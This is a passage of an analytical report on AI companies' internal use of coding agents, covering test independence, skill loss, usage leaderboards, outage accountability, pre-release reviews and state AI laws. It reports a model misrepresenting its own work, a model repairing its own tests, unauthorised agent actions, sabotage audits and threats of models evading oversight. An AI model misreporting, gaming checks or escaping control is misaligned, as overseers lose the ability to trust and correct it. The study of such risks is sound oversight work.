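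Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. But the researchers had only one attempt, while the agents could try, measure and revise, so the study doesn't show how the researchers would have done with the same chance. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

Both studies suggest that agents can do useful safety research when they have a reliable score to improve. Anthropic concluded from the April experiment that designing good evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck, in place of having and testing ideas. That makes it more important to protect the tests, because agents that optimise against a faulty test may only learn to exploit its faults.

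### How to make the tests more independent

Outside evaluators can help if they have enough time. Apollo Research received one version of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26. Its outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial new experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic published a joint summary stating that Apollo's work shouldn't count as evidence either way. The UK institute had three days, which was enough to run existing tests but probably not to design many new ones.

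Outsiders also need access to private material. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) describes an arrangement that let METR read everything the company had redacted and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. A similar reviewer could inspect the test software and its change history.

Using judges from different companies should reduce shared errors. For one set of tests, Anthropic used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to score each transcript, and Opus 4.6 was at or near the top on most safety measures. This makes it less likely that Claude's good results come only from inflated scores by Claude judges. However, the chart shows only the average of the three scores. Publishing them separately would show whether the Claude judge scored Claude models more favorably than the other two did.

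Human readers are still necessary. In one exercise, Anthropic trained models to sabotage the company and checked whether its automated audit could identify them. The audit succeeded with a human reviewer involved, but its scores alone didn't always distinguish a dangerous model from one that was merely unreliable. The sabotage was fairly overt, so the audit might have missed a subtler model. A company could repeat such exercises for each new judge and have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge rated harmless.

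More time before release would make all of this easier. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was releasing models every month or two and giving outside testers only days. With a longer schedule, engineers could read every change to the test software before anyone relied on the results.

A company could also forbid the model under test from editing its own tests and have an older model repair them instead. The older model would probably be slower and would share some of the new model's blind spots, but it wouldn't have a fault that first appeared in the new model. An outside reviewer could check the software's change history to see whether the company had followed the rule.

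## Skills, mentoring and pressure to use the tools

Anthropic and OpenAI still rely on people who can tell good work from bad. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, some engineers worried that they were losing this ability because they used Claude so much. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the same coding skills that may fade with overuse. One engineer said the main danger was losing the ability to use AI safely on tasks that mattered, rather than the ability to work alone.

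Others said they learn less about a system because Claude often takes them straight to the fault. Debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, which teaches people how the system works. One engineer, who used to explore every setting of a new tool, could still answer colleagues' questions about older tools from memory but now had to ask AI about new ones. Another thought Claude could let people skip the easy version of a task, which would have prepared them for a harder one.

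### The same problem in factories and cockpits

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. A machine ran the process in normal conditions, while a human operator watched and took over if something went wrong. But skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who had only been watching might perform like a beginner. The operator would also have to take over when the job needed more skill than usual.

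Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have those skills. The skills would be hard to teach in a classroom, because people develop this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing what happens.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's June 2026 essay seemed to lack this kind of knowledge. On days when everything breaks, the employee said, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

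Unlike chemical plant operators, software engineers have to take over quickly mainly during outages, because a pull request can wait while they work out what it does. An engineer who has always let Claude investigate outages may never learn to spot a wrong diagnosis, such as the one Palcuie had to keep correcting.

Anthropic is hiring more people who already have such experience. In The Decoder's *Returns on intuition*, co-founder Jack Clark says that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Hiring these people should help Anthropic supervise its models now. But today's senior engineers mostly developed their intuition before agents could do the work. If other companies also hire fewer beginners, fewer people will get the practice they need to develop it.

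Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift or, where that was impractical, having them practise on a simulator. Some of Anthropic's engineers already do something like this manual practice. One occasionally solves a problem without Claude to stay sharp, even when Claude could easily handle it. A software company could also simulate an outage by giving engineers the records of an old one and asking them to find the cause without AI.

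Such practice may become more necessary as the models improve. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. An engineer who corrects Claude once a month gets far less practice than one who corrects it ten times a day.

### Whether the lost skills still matter

Several interviewees weren't worried. One admitted to losing engineering skills but expected to recover them if necessary, adding, "I just don't need them anymore!" Another objected to the phrase "getting rusty" because it assumes that coding will return to the way it was. Others saw the change as part of a long trend. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, until newer programming languages did it for them. One engineer who made this comparison pointed out that most programmers then lost their deep understanding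 of memory.

The comparison has limits, because Claude has to interpret requests in ordinary English and sometimes gets them wrong. The software that translates a programming language into machine instructions follows fixed rules and very rarely makes a mistake, so few programmers need to check its output. The engineer who expects to recover old skills may well be right, since relearning is usually faster than learning, but this doesn't help someone who never had them. A senior engineer who had learned to program "the hard way" usually knew what a good answer should look like, but thought that someone earlier in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving.

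Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence that expertise in the task still matters. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by users in general, not just Anthropic's staff. A model rated each user's expertise in the task. Sessions counted as a "verified success" if there was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

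A background in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The less worried engineers therefore seem to be right that knowing how to code matters less than it used to, but understanding the problem still matters a good deal.

As with Anthropic's internal success rates, a session could count as a success even if the user missed a subtle fault. The ratings of expertise and success also came from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made a user look more expert.

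### An experiment on learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help stops people from learning. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research through the company's fellowship programme. They paid 52 programmers from a crowd-work platform $150 each to take part. All used the programming language Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do other work while it waits.

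Half the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two programs, one that printed a message every second while other functions ran and one that retrieved records and handled missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, all of which people need when they check code written by a model.

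According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17, but the conclusion is the same. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one in a hundred experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain because each group had only 26 people, and by a rough calculation the true gap could be as small as 4 percentage points or as large as 27.

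The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. But four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

The two groups' quiz scores differed most on debugging questions. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think people learned from fixing these errors themselves. This is plausible, because some were hard to fix without understanding the ideas the quiz tested.

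They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
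| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 AI users in the first three rows averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. So half of the AI users accounted for nearly all of the gap between the two groups.

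The participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, so these patterns don't show that asking for explanations prevents the harm. Some of the groups are also tiny, and Anthropic makes no causal claim.

Other trials suggest that the way people use AI matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help made later unaided work worse, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.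 Researchers would have to randomly assign people to use AI in different ways to find out whether the way they use it causes these differences.

#### What the experiment can't show about senior staff

Shen and Tamkin measured how much people learned about something new in an hour or so. They didn't test whether someone who has been debugging for 20 years gets worse at it after a year of delegating to Claude. Many senior engineers worry about this. One Anthropic employee quoted in the June 2026 essay hadn't written any code for about five months. To measure such a loss, a company would have to test the same engineers without AI every few months and compare those who regularly practise by hand with those who don't.

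Experience didn't clearly protect participants in the experiment from the lower quiz scores seen among AI users. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior" in its summary. A senior engineer who has Claude handle an unfamiliar library may therefore learn no more about it than a junior one would. She would still have her general knowledge of how programs fail, which the quiz wasn't designed to measure.

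The conditions also differed from those of a real job. Participants had been told to work as fast as possible and had no reason to remember Trio afterwards, while an employee who will maintain a program for years has more reason to understand it. But participants had to write their questions and put the answers into their code, and agents require less of this. Shen and Tamkin didn't test agents, but expect them to harm learning more.

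Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping people from using AI even in a one-hour experiment. In the first two pilots, about 35% and 25% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

### Asking Claude instead of a colleague

Engineers also learn from one another, and they now learn partly from Claude. One Anthropic employee interviewed in 2025 asked far more questions than before but sent 80 to 90% of them to Claude. Another said they depended on teammates 80% less, but that "the last 20% is crucial". About half the interviewees said collaboration in their team hadn't changed. Others had noticed a large change, including one who worked much more with Claude than with any colleague.

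Faster answers help, especially for people who feel bad about interrupting someone. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with fewer questions, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. They may well get better answers, but whether they learn faster probably depends on what they ask for, since the participants who used AI mainly to fix their code did worst in Shen and Tamkin's quiz.

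A good mentor sometimes holds back the answer and asks what the junior engineer has already tried. Claude Code has a "Learning" mode meant to help users understand the work, but an engineer with a deadline may not turn it on. A mentor may also notice that the engineer is asking the wrong question. If a new engineer asks how to make a slow report run faster, Claude may simply speed it up, while a colleague might know that nobody reads the report any more.

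OpenAI's researchers now ask other teams for less help, as the drop in help-channel posts and office-hours attendance showed. OpenAI says the team that ended its office hours did so to spend the time improving its systems. That may be a better use of the time, and may prevent some problems. But the team also loses a warning sign, because a sudden rise in questions can mean that something has broken.

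If agents answer only the routine questions, the remaining posts may be more useful, because the team can concentrate on unusual problems. OpenAI's chart counts posts per day and doesn't show whether routine or unusual questions have declined. A serious fault can also look routine at first. If 20 researchers separately ask their agents to work around the same failure, each may get a working fix without the responsible team learning about the problem.

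Another employee quoted in Anthropic's June 2026 essay said that work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors between humans", and missed it. Helping a colleague with a script created a small debt and made the two people a little more aware of each other. Claude is faster and nobody owes it anything, but the employee called each request to it "a lost bid for human collaboration". Losing these favors could affect oversight as well as morale, because people probably find it easier to tell a colleague that her plan looks wrong if they have helped each other before.

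The Claude Code team noticed the change too. Its head of engineering told Fortune (2026) that the work had begun to feel lonely because everyone was spending so much time with their agents. Anthropic started holding hackathons, as well as lunches where people program in pairs and show each other how they use Claude Code. She considered both successful and said she learned something every time she watched a colleague work. These events probably restore some of the contact and learning, but engineers who get stuck between events will still ask Claude first.

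### Targets and rankings

Engineers who want to practise by hand need an employer who doesn't mind if they use AI less, but some large technology companies have pressed staff to use it more. In November 2025, Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that performance reviews would cover their "AI-driven impact" from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reported that the policy was in full effect by February 2026. "Impact" could mean results rather than use, but some employees still competed over how much they used AI.

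Meta had an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model, which Meta's staff reportedly use a lot. People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down*, citing The Information, reports that it ranked the top 250 users by the number of tokens they used and awarded badges such as "Token Legend". Over 30 days, employees used around 60 trillion tokens. The top user alone used 281 billion, an average of about 108,000 per second. The count includes text the models read as well as text they wrote, and agents may read the same files many times, but no person could have followed more than a tiny part of it.

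Fortune (2026) reported in April that some Meta employees had left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard's creator took it down two days after the press revealed it, and Meta said it hadn't asked the creator to do so. The company reportedly had a separate, official dashboard of engineers' token use. In January it had also changed its review system so that bonuses for the best performers could reach 200%, which gave people a strong reason to look productive.

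Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began ranking staff by token use. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, citing the Financial Times, describes employees who gave agents unnecessary tasks to increase their token use. "There is just so much pressure to use these tools," one said. Officially, token use didn't count in performance reviews, but another employee said, "Managers are looking at it."

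Microsoft has a leaderboard too. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, some of its most senior engineers were in the top five, although people at that level had generally written little code before. Vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings were in the top 20. One engineer admitted inflating his token use to avoid being seen as using too little AI, rather than to get onto the leaderboard.

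Besides encouraging waste, a token ranking could reward the habits that went with poor learning in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. The people who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors probably used few tokens and so would rank below those who repeatedly had the assistant check and fix their code. The second group made more requests, took longest and scored 24%.

Amazon and Meta have begun to move away from AI usage targets. In October 2026, Amazon warned its engineers that treating AI metrics as performance targets could raise costs, and told them to judge AI by its effect on customers and the business, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that the company still expects AI to be central to software development.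 Meta has also told engineers that it will no longer use token counts or adoption dashboards to judge their impact, according to *Meta Removes AI Token Consumption Metrics from Developer Performance Reviews*, a brief news summary.

Employees lose their main reason to waste tokens when a company stops counting how many they use. They may still feel pressure to use AI, because a manager who believes good engineers use it heavily can think less of someone who doesn't.

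Anthropic's policy of not rewarding lines of code is sensible, but it covers only one measure and doesn't rule out informal pressure. One of the 2025 interviewees disliked how often colleagues answered a question with "have you asked Claude?" A new employee who hears this several times will probably stop asking people, even though nobody who says it is enforcing a target. OpenAI has promoted its tools more openly, through its Codex training campaign.

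### Whether staff can criticise the product

Engineers at an AI company may find it awkward to criticise a product that funds their salary and, if they own shares, affects their wealth. There is little public evidence on whether they can criticise it. They can clearly report faults, as the Claude Code team's busy feedback channel shows. But reporting a broken feature is easier than telling managers that the whole company relies on the tool too much.

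Anthropic has published some criticism of this broader kind. One interviewee told the company that "spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling", and another felt they were coming to work every day to put themselves out of a job. The company also publicised Shen and Tamkin's result, which is inconvenient for a business that sells coding agents, although the assistant in the experiment ran on a rival's model. These examples show that Anthropic tolerates some criticism in public, but not how much its staff leave unsaid, because the company chose which remarks to print and its survey asked for respondents' names.

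A departing researcher accused OpenAI of silencing research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. This is one person's allegation about research rather than the tools employees use at work, so it doesn't show whether an OpenAI engineer could safely tell her manager that Codex was making her worse at her job.

None of these accounts describes a company punishing an employee for criticising its tools, and none compares what staff say under their own names with what they say anonymously. Anthropic has acknowledged that future research would benefit from anonymous answers. It could send the same questions to two randomly chosen groups of employees and ask only one group for names. If the anonymous group reported smaller benefits or more worry about lost skills, the difference would show roughly how much people hold back when they give their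 names.

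## Who decides and who is responsible

Software teams usually hold the person who submits a change responsible for it, whatever tools they used. If a repaired export button breaks again, colleagues go to the engineer whose name is on the pull request. Anthropic applies this rule even to bugs that appear after release.

The rule made sense partly because the person who submitted a change had normally written it. She knew what it was meant to do and where she had cut corners, so she could explain a failure and might have prevented it by taking more care. An engineer who directs several agents may know much less about the changes she submits. If five agents each finish one change an hour, she has 12 minutes per change, including the time she spends giving the agents new instructions. If she needs half an hour to understand a change properly, she can fully answer for at most two of the five changes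 submitted under her name.

Naming her is still useful because somebody has to take questions and arrange the repair, and she can do that for many changes. But holding her responsible can't make her more careful once she has no time to check the changes properly. By then, whoever set her workload has more influence over the quality of the code than she does. At the customer-support firm that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests, and no pull request records that decision. To keep the rule working, a company could limit how many unfinished changes one person may have open, or let engineers turn down work they can't check.

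Lopopolo, who compared himself to a technical lead over 500 people, is responsible for the written rules and a sample of the results, not for every line of code. Managers have long worked this way, but their employees could explain their choices, object to a bad instruction and lose their jobs over a careless mistake. An agent can produce an explanation, but a company can't hold it to account, so either the lead takes on the responsibility that employees would have held or no one does.

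### The Amazon outages

In March 2026, Amazon had to say who was responsible for an AI-related failure after four serious incidents hit its retail website in one week. One lasted six hours and left shoppers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) relays a Financial Times report about a document that Amazon staff prepared for a meeting on the outages. The document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

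Amazon disputed the newspaper's account, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting a user error have a broader impact than it should have. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked the distinction between bad code and bad advice.

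Amazon is partly right, because the wiki was already wrong and an engineer who read it directly could have made the same mistake. But "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with the company's own description of what happened. Someone who opens an old wiki page may notice its date or a reference to a system that no longer exists, while a tool's answer may leave out both. The phrase "user error" refers only to the engineer, but at least three other groups could have prevented the outage: the people who maintained the wiki, the team that let the tool draw on it, and the designers of the system that let one error spread.

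The Financial Times had already blamed Amazon's AI tools for a disruption the previous December at AWS, its cloud computing business. Amazon called that user error too. Somebody had incorrectly set up a role (a set of access permissions), and the resulting fault affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. That is true of the faulty permissions, but an agent may be able to do more with them before anyone notices. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* says many outlets picked up the story because it raised the question of "who — or what" is responsible when something goes wrong.

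#### Did Amazon require senior approval?

The press and the company also disagree about what changed afterwards. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, attributes the plan to an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology, but adds that Amazon says no such requirement exists. Roytburg reports that CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon confirms that it took two smaller steps, making peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the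 December incident and updating its internal guidance after the March one.

A rule like the one in the press reports would have two weaknesses. If a senior engineer has eight junior colleagues who each submit four AI-assisted changes a day, spending 15 minutes on each change would take her eight hours a day. She would probably start approving changes without reading them, and each change would then have two responsible people, neither of whom fully understood it. The rule would also depend on knowing which changes are AI-assisted. An engineer who asks a tool for advice and then makes the change by hand might not count it as AI-assisted, so the rule might have missed the one incident that Amazon says involved AI.

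Treadwell's "controlled friction" avoids the second problem if it applies to every change to checkout or pricing, whether a person or an AI proposed it. It also focuses reviewers' time on the changes where a mistake would do the most harm, as Anthropic does when it requires code owners to read changes to the core of Claude Code.

### Who makes decisions about the models

Frontier developers also have to decide which models to train, test and use. OpenAI says that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write, but this is only weak evidence that people make those decisions.

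Agents can affect a decision without making it. OpenAI sorts research work into six phases defined by Epoch AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent output grew in every phase between January and August 2026. An executive deciding whether to scale up a model relies on analysis and reports of the experiments. If agents ran the tests, interpreted the results and drafted the summary, the executive still makes the choice but may be choosing among options that the agents selected. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to repair the software for the model's own tests, so the model worked on the evidence for a decision about itself.

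The evidence is also getting harder to interpret. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the model reached the top of the scale on many of its most objective tests, so the company now depends more on noisy trends and on reports from staff, which it calls "inherently subjective". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision on risk, therefore has to rely more on personal judgement. That judgement is a real check only if the officer has enough time to question the evidence and the authority to delay a model that colleagues are eager to use.

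### Clearing a model for staff use

Anthropic used to let its staff use a new version of a model as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could therefore operate as coding agents inside the company's systems before anyone had specifically reviewed their alignment. For Mythos Preview, whose abilities had improved greatly in training, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before widespread internal use.

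During those 24 hours, only a small group could test the model, and staff couldn't use it in Claude Code or similar tools. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) carried out about a dozen assessments in parallel. They ran a version of the automated audit described earlier, looked for signs that the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to persuade it to act against the company. They also replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents to see how the new model would handle them. The team combined its findings into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. Staff received the model on February 24, 2026.

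The review found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals, but it found that the model sometimes misrepresented its own work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it hadn't. Anthropic acknowledges that the review missed the most concerning behaviour it saw from Mythos Preview, which appeared only after staff began using the model under monitoring.

Part of the reason is that some unwanted behaviour is very rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its responses, the chance of seeing at least one case in n responses is:

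P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 responses, a test of 10,000 responses has a 63% chance of including a case, and testers need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance. Through monitoring, Anthropic found several kinds of unwanted behaviour in early versions at rates below one in 10,000, and some at rates below two in a million. At two in a million, testers need about 1.5 million responses for a 95% chance. They or their software would also have to recognise the case.

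A longer review would help, but Anthropic describes two problems that more time alone wouldn't solve. Very long work sessions, which worried the company most, are hard for its automated auditor to simulate. And a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of tasks a whole company gives a model, and adding testers would defeat the purpose of restricting access. The company could reduce the second problem by giving the model to staff in stages, with a review after each one.

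In practice, employees complete the safety test by doing their jobs. This is defensible if the monitoring is good and the early tasks can't cause much damage, and the 24-hour review was clearly better than no review. The approval process is more open to criticism, because research leaders reviewed the recommendation and their teams were probably among those with the most to gain from early access. An outside reviewer, or a senior employee who doesn't depend on the model, could share the decision. Anthropic has said it will repeat the exercise for future models and practise the tests on earlier versions first.

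In 2026 OpenAI paused internal access to a model that had taken unauthorised actions. It later restored limited access with a new monitor, which can interrupt a session and alert the user. According to OpenAI, the user then examines the session and may let it continue if the alarm was false. The user is likely to know the task best, but is also waiting for the result. For serious alarms, a second person with no stake in the result would be a more reliable judge.

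### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence of what a company loses when it stops. After a security incident in July, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, when it announced the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

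On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI required staff to run the model only in more secure research environments. In the following week, computing allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%, while computing allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

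OpenAI doesn't state the starting amounts, but the percentages imply them approximately. If A is the computing that Astra-class models had before the rule and B is what the others had, then:

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

This gives B ≈ 2.9A. Astra-class models therefore accounted for about a quarter of this computing before the restriction and about a tenth a week later, while the total fell by only about 2%.

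So restricting one model left very few machines idle, and an executive considering such a restriction would overstate the loss by counting all the affected computing. The loss was the delay to Astra, plus whatever value the company gave up by running other experiments instead. OpenAI didn't measure either. The replacement work might have been nearly as useful, or researchers might have run low-priority experiments because the processors were available. The comparison covers just one week, and Astra's allocation had already fallen before that week began.

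The same figures suggest that restricting a single model does little to slow a company down. That is fine if the aim is to contain the model, but if the aim is to give safety research time to catch up, moving the computing to other models may undo part of the benefit. Experiments on less capable models are probably safer, though. OpenAI similarly argues that discussions about the pace of AI should consider where computing goes when a model is restricted.

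These data measure how OpenAI allocates computing, not how much its staff depend on their agents. A company can reassign a processor within hours, but an engineer who hasn't written code for five months can't regain speed so easily. To measure that dependence, OpenAI would have to record what happens when it takes an agent away from the people who use it, for example how many tasks they finish and whether questions return to the help channel that has gone quiet. The pause in internal access was an opportunity to do this, but OpenAI's account of it includes no such figures, and staff may have switched to other models.

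This kind of dependence affects who is really free to decide. Delaying a model that nobody uses yet causes little disruption, but an executive will want much stronger evidence of danger before withdrawing a model if hundreds of projects would stall without it.

### What the law requires

For a long time, nobody outside the AI companies had a formal role in deciding how they used their own models. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment seemed to be absent. They were most worried that a misaligned model used in AI research could escape its developer's control, and that a company could gain great power without outsiders noticing. Apollo Research, where they worked, argued that companies have strong reasons to keep their best systems to themselves, because they can use them to automate research talent, their scarcest resource, while staying out of sight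 of regulators and competitors.

California's SB 53 now covers some of this. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Carnegie Endowment (2025) links this last requirement to growing concern that advanced systems could evade the controls on them.

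The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. These summaries are confidential, and California Legislature documents show that the law exempts them from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on serious safety incidents, but only with anonymised and combined information.

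New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law closely, in places word for word. In both states, the form for reporting a critical safety incident must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* differs from California's law in requiring companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to get the state office's agreement before sending their summaries less often than every three months. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and its law protects whistleblowers. New York's legislators removed similar protections from their bill.

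Both laws place the duties on the company, so no one has to decide which engineer was at fault. But New York's law expressly leaves developers free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. A company could presumably still blame a customer or an employee in court, as Amazon blamed an engineer in its posts.

The laws also don't cover most of the practices in this report, because they concern catastrophes rather than harms such as a six-hour website outage caused by a pull request no one read. New York defines a catastrophe as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and that involves a model in particular ways, such as helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control.

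Internal use also creates fewer public duties than release does. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and New York's text defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A company that keeps a model entirely for its own staff can therefore avoid that report, though its framework and confidential summaries must still cover catastrophic risks from the model. The state would have to rely largely on what the company tells it because, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, neither law requires an outside audit. An early version of the New York bill would have required one.

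### Reviews that companies can leave

Without a legal requirement, outside reviews depend on the companies' consent. The broadest so far, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one about all four. METR concluded that the agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, but couldn't have made them highly robust.

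METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and it plans to repeat the assessments periodically. This suits internal use, because giving an old model new permissions may change the risk without a new release to prompt a review. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

The companies kept a good deal of control in other ways. Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its private information. If five companies had started and the one with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on the other four without knowing about the fifth. There is no sign that this happened. Companies could also redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

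METR says that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this influenced the process. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A careful reviewer might reasonably drop weak claims anyway. Avoiding comparisons is a greater loss, because a regulator or an employee would want to know which company monitors its agents least well. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to their models and free usage. Taking no payment removes one conflict of interest but leaves the more important one, since a company may deny future access to a reviewer that upsets it.

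A voluntary review can still be thorough. When METR examined Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it interviewed important employees and saw an unredacted draft of a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams (METR, 2025). An internal critic may know where the weak points are, so METR probably learned more from that review than it could have from the finished risk report.

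### The companies' case for secrecy and speed

The companies have reasons to resist more disclosure. Details of how a developer trains or monitors its models could help competitors or someone trying to defeat its security. OpenAI promises to keep reporting on how far it has automated its research, while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". Sam McCandlish made a similar argument for the redactions in METR's November review of Anthropic. Both state laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets or security, but the company must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

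This is a good argument against publishing everything. It is a much weaker argument against showing the material to an outside reviewer bound to confidentiality, as Anthropic has done with METR. It is also weaker for some kinds of information, since a rival would learn little from knowing how many people approved a model for internal use or how long they had to consider it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defensive systems. OpenAI also says that automated research could help solve alignment and secure critical infrastructure. Anthropic acted on similar reasoning when it gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for cyber defence instead of releasing it to everyone. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls the defence argument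 circular because it offers more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI.

Defenders may still need capable models if attackers are going to have them. That is a reason to get good defensive tools to the people who need them, but it doesn't settle how quickly a developer should give a new model access to its own systems. The review of Mythos Preview took 24 hours. A two-week review would delay defenders only modestly, and the company would be more likely to find a serious fault before the model started working on its code.

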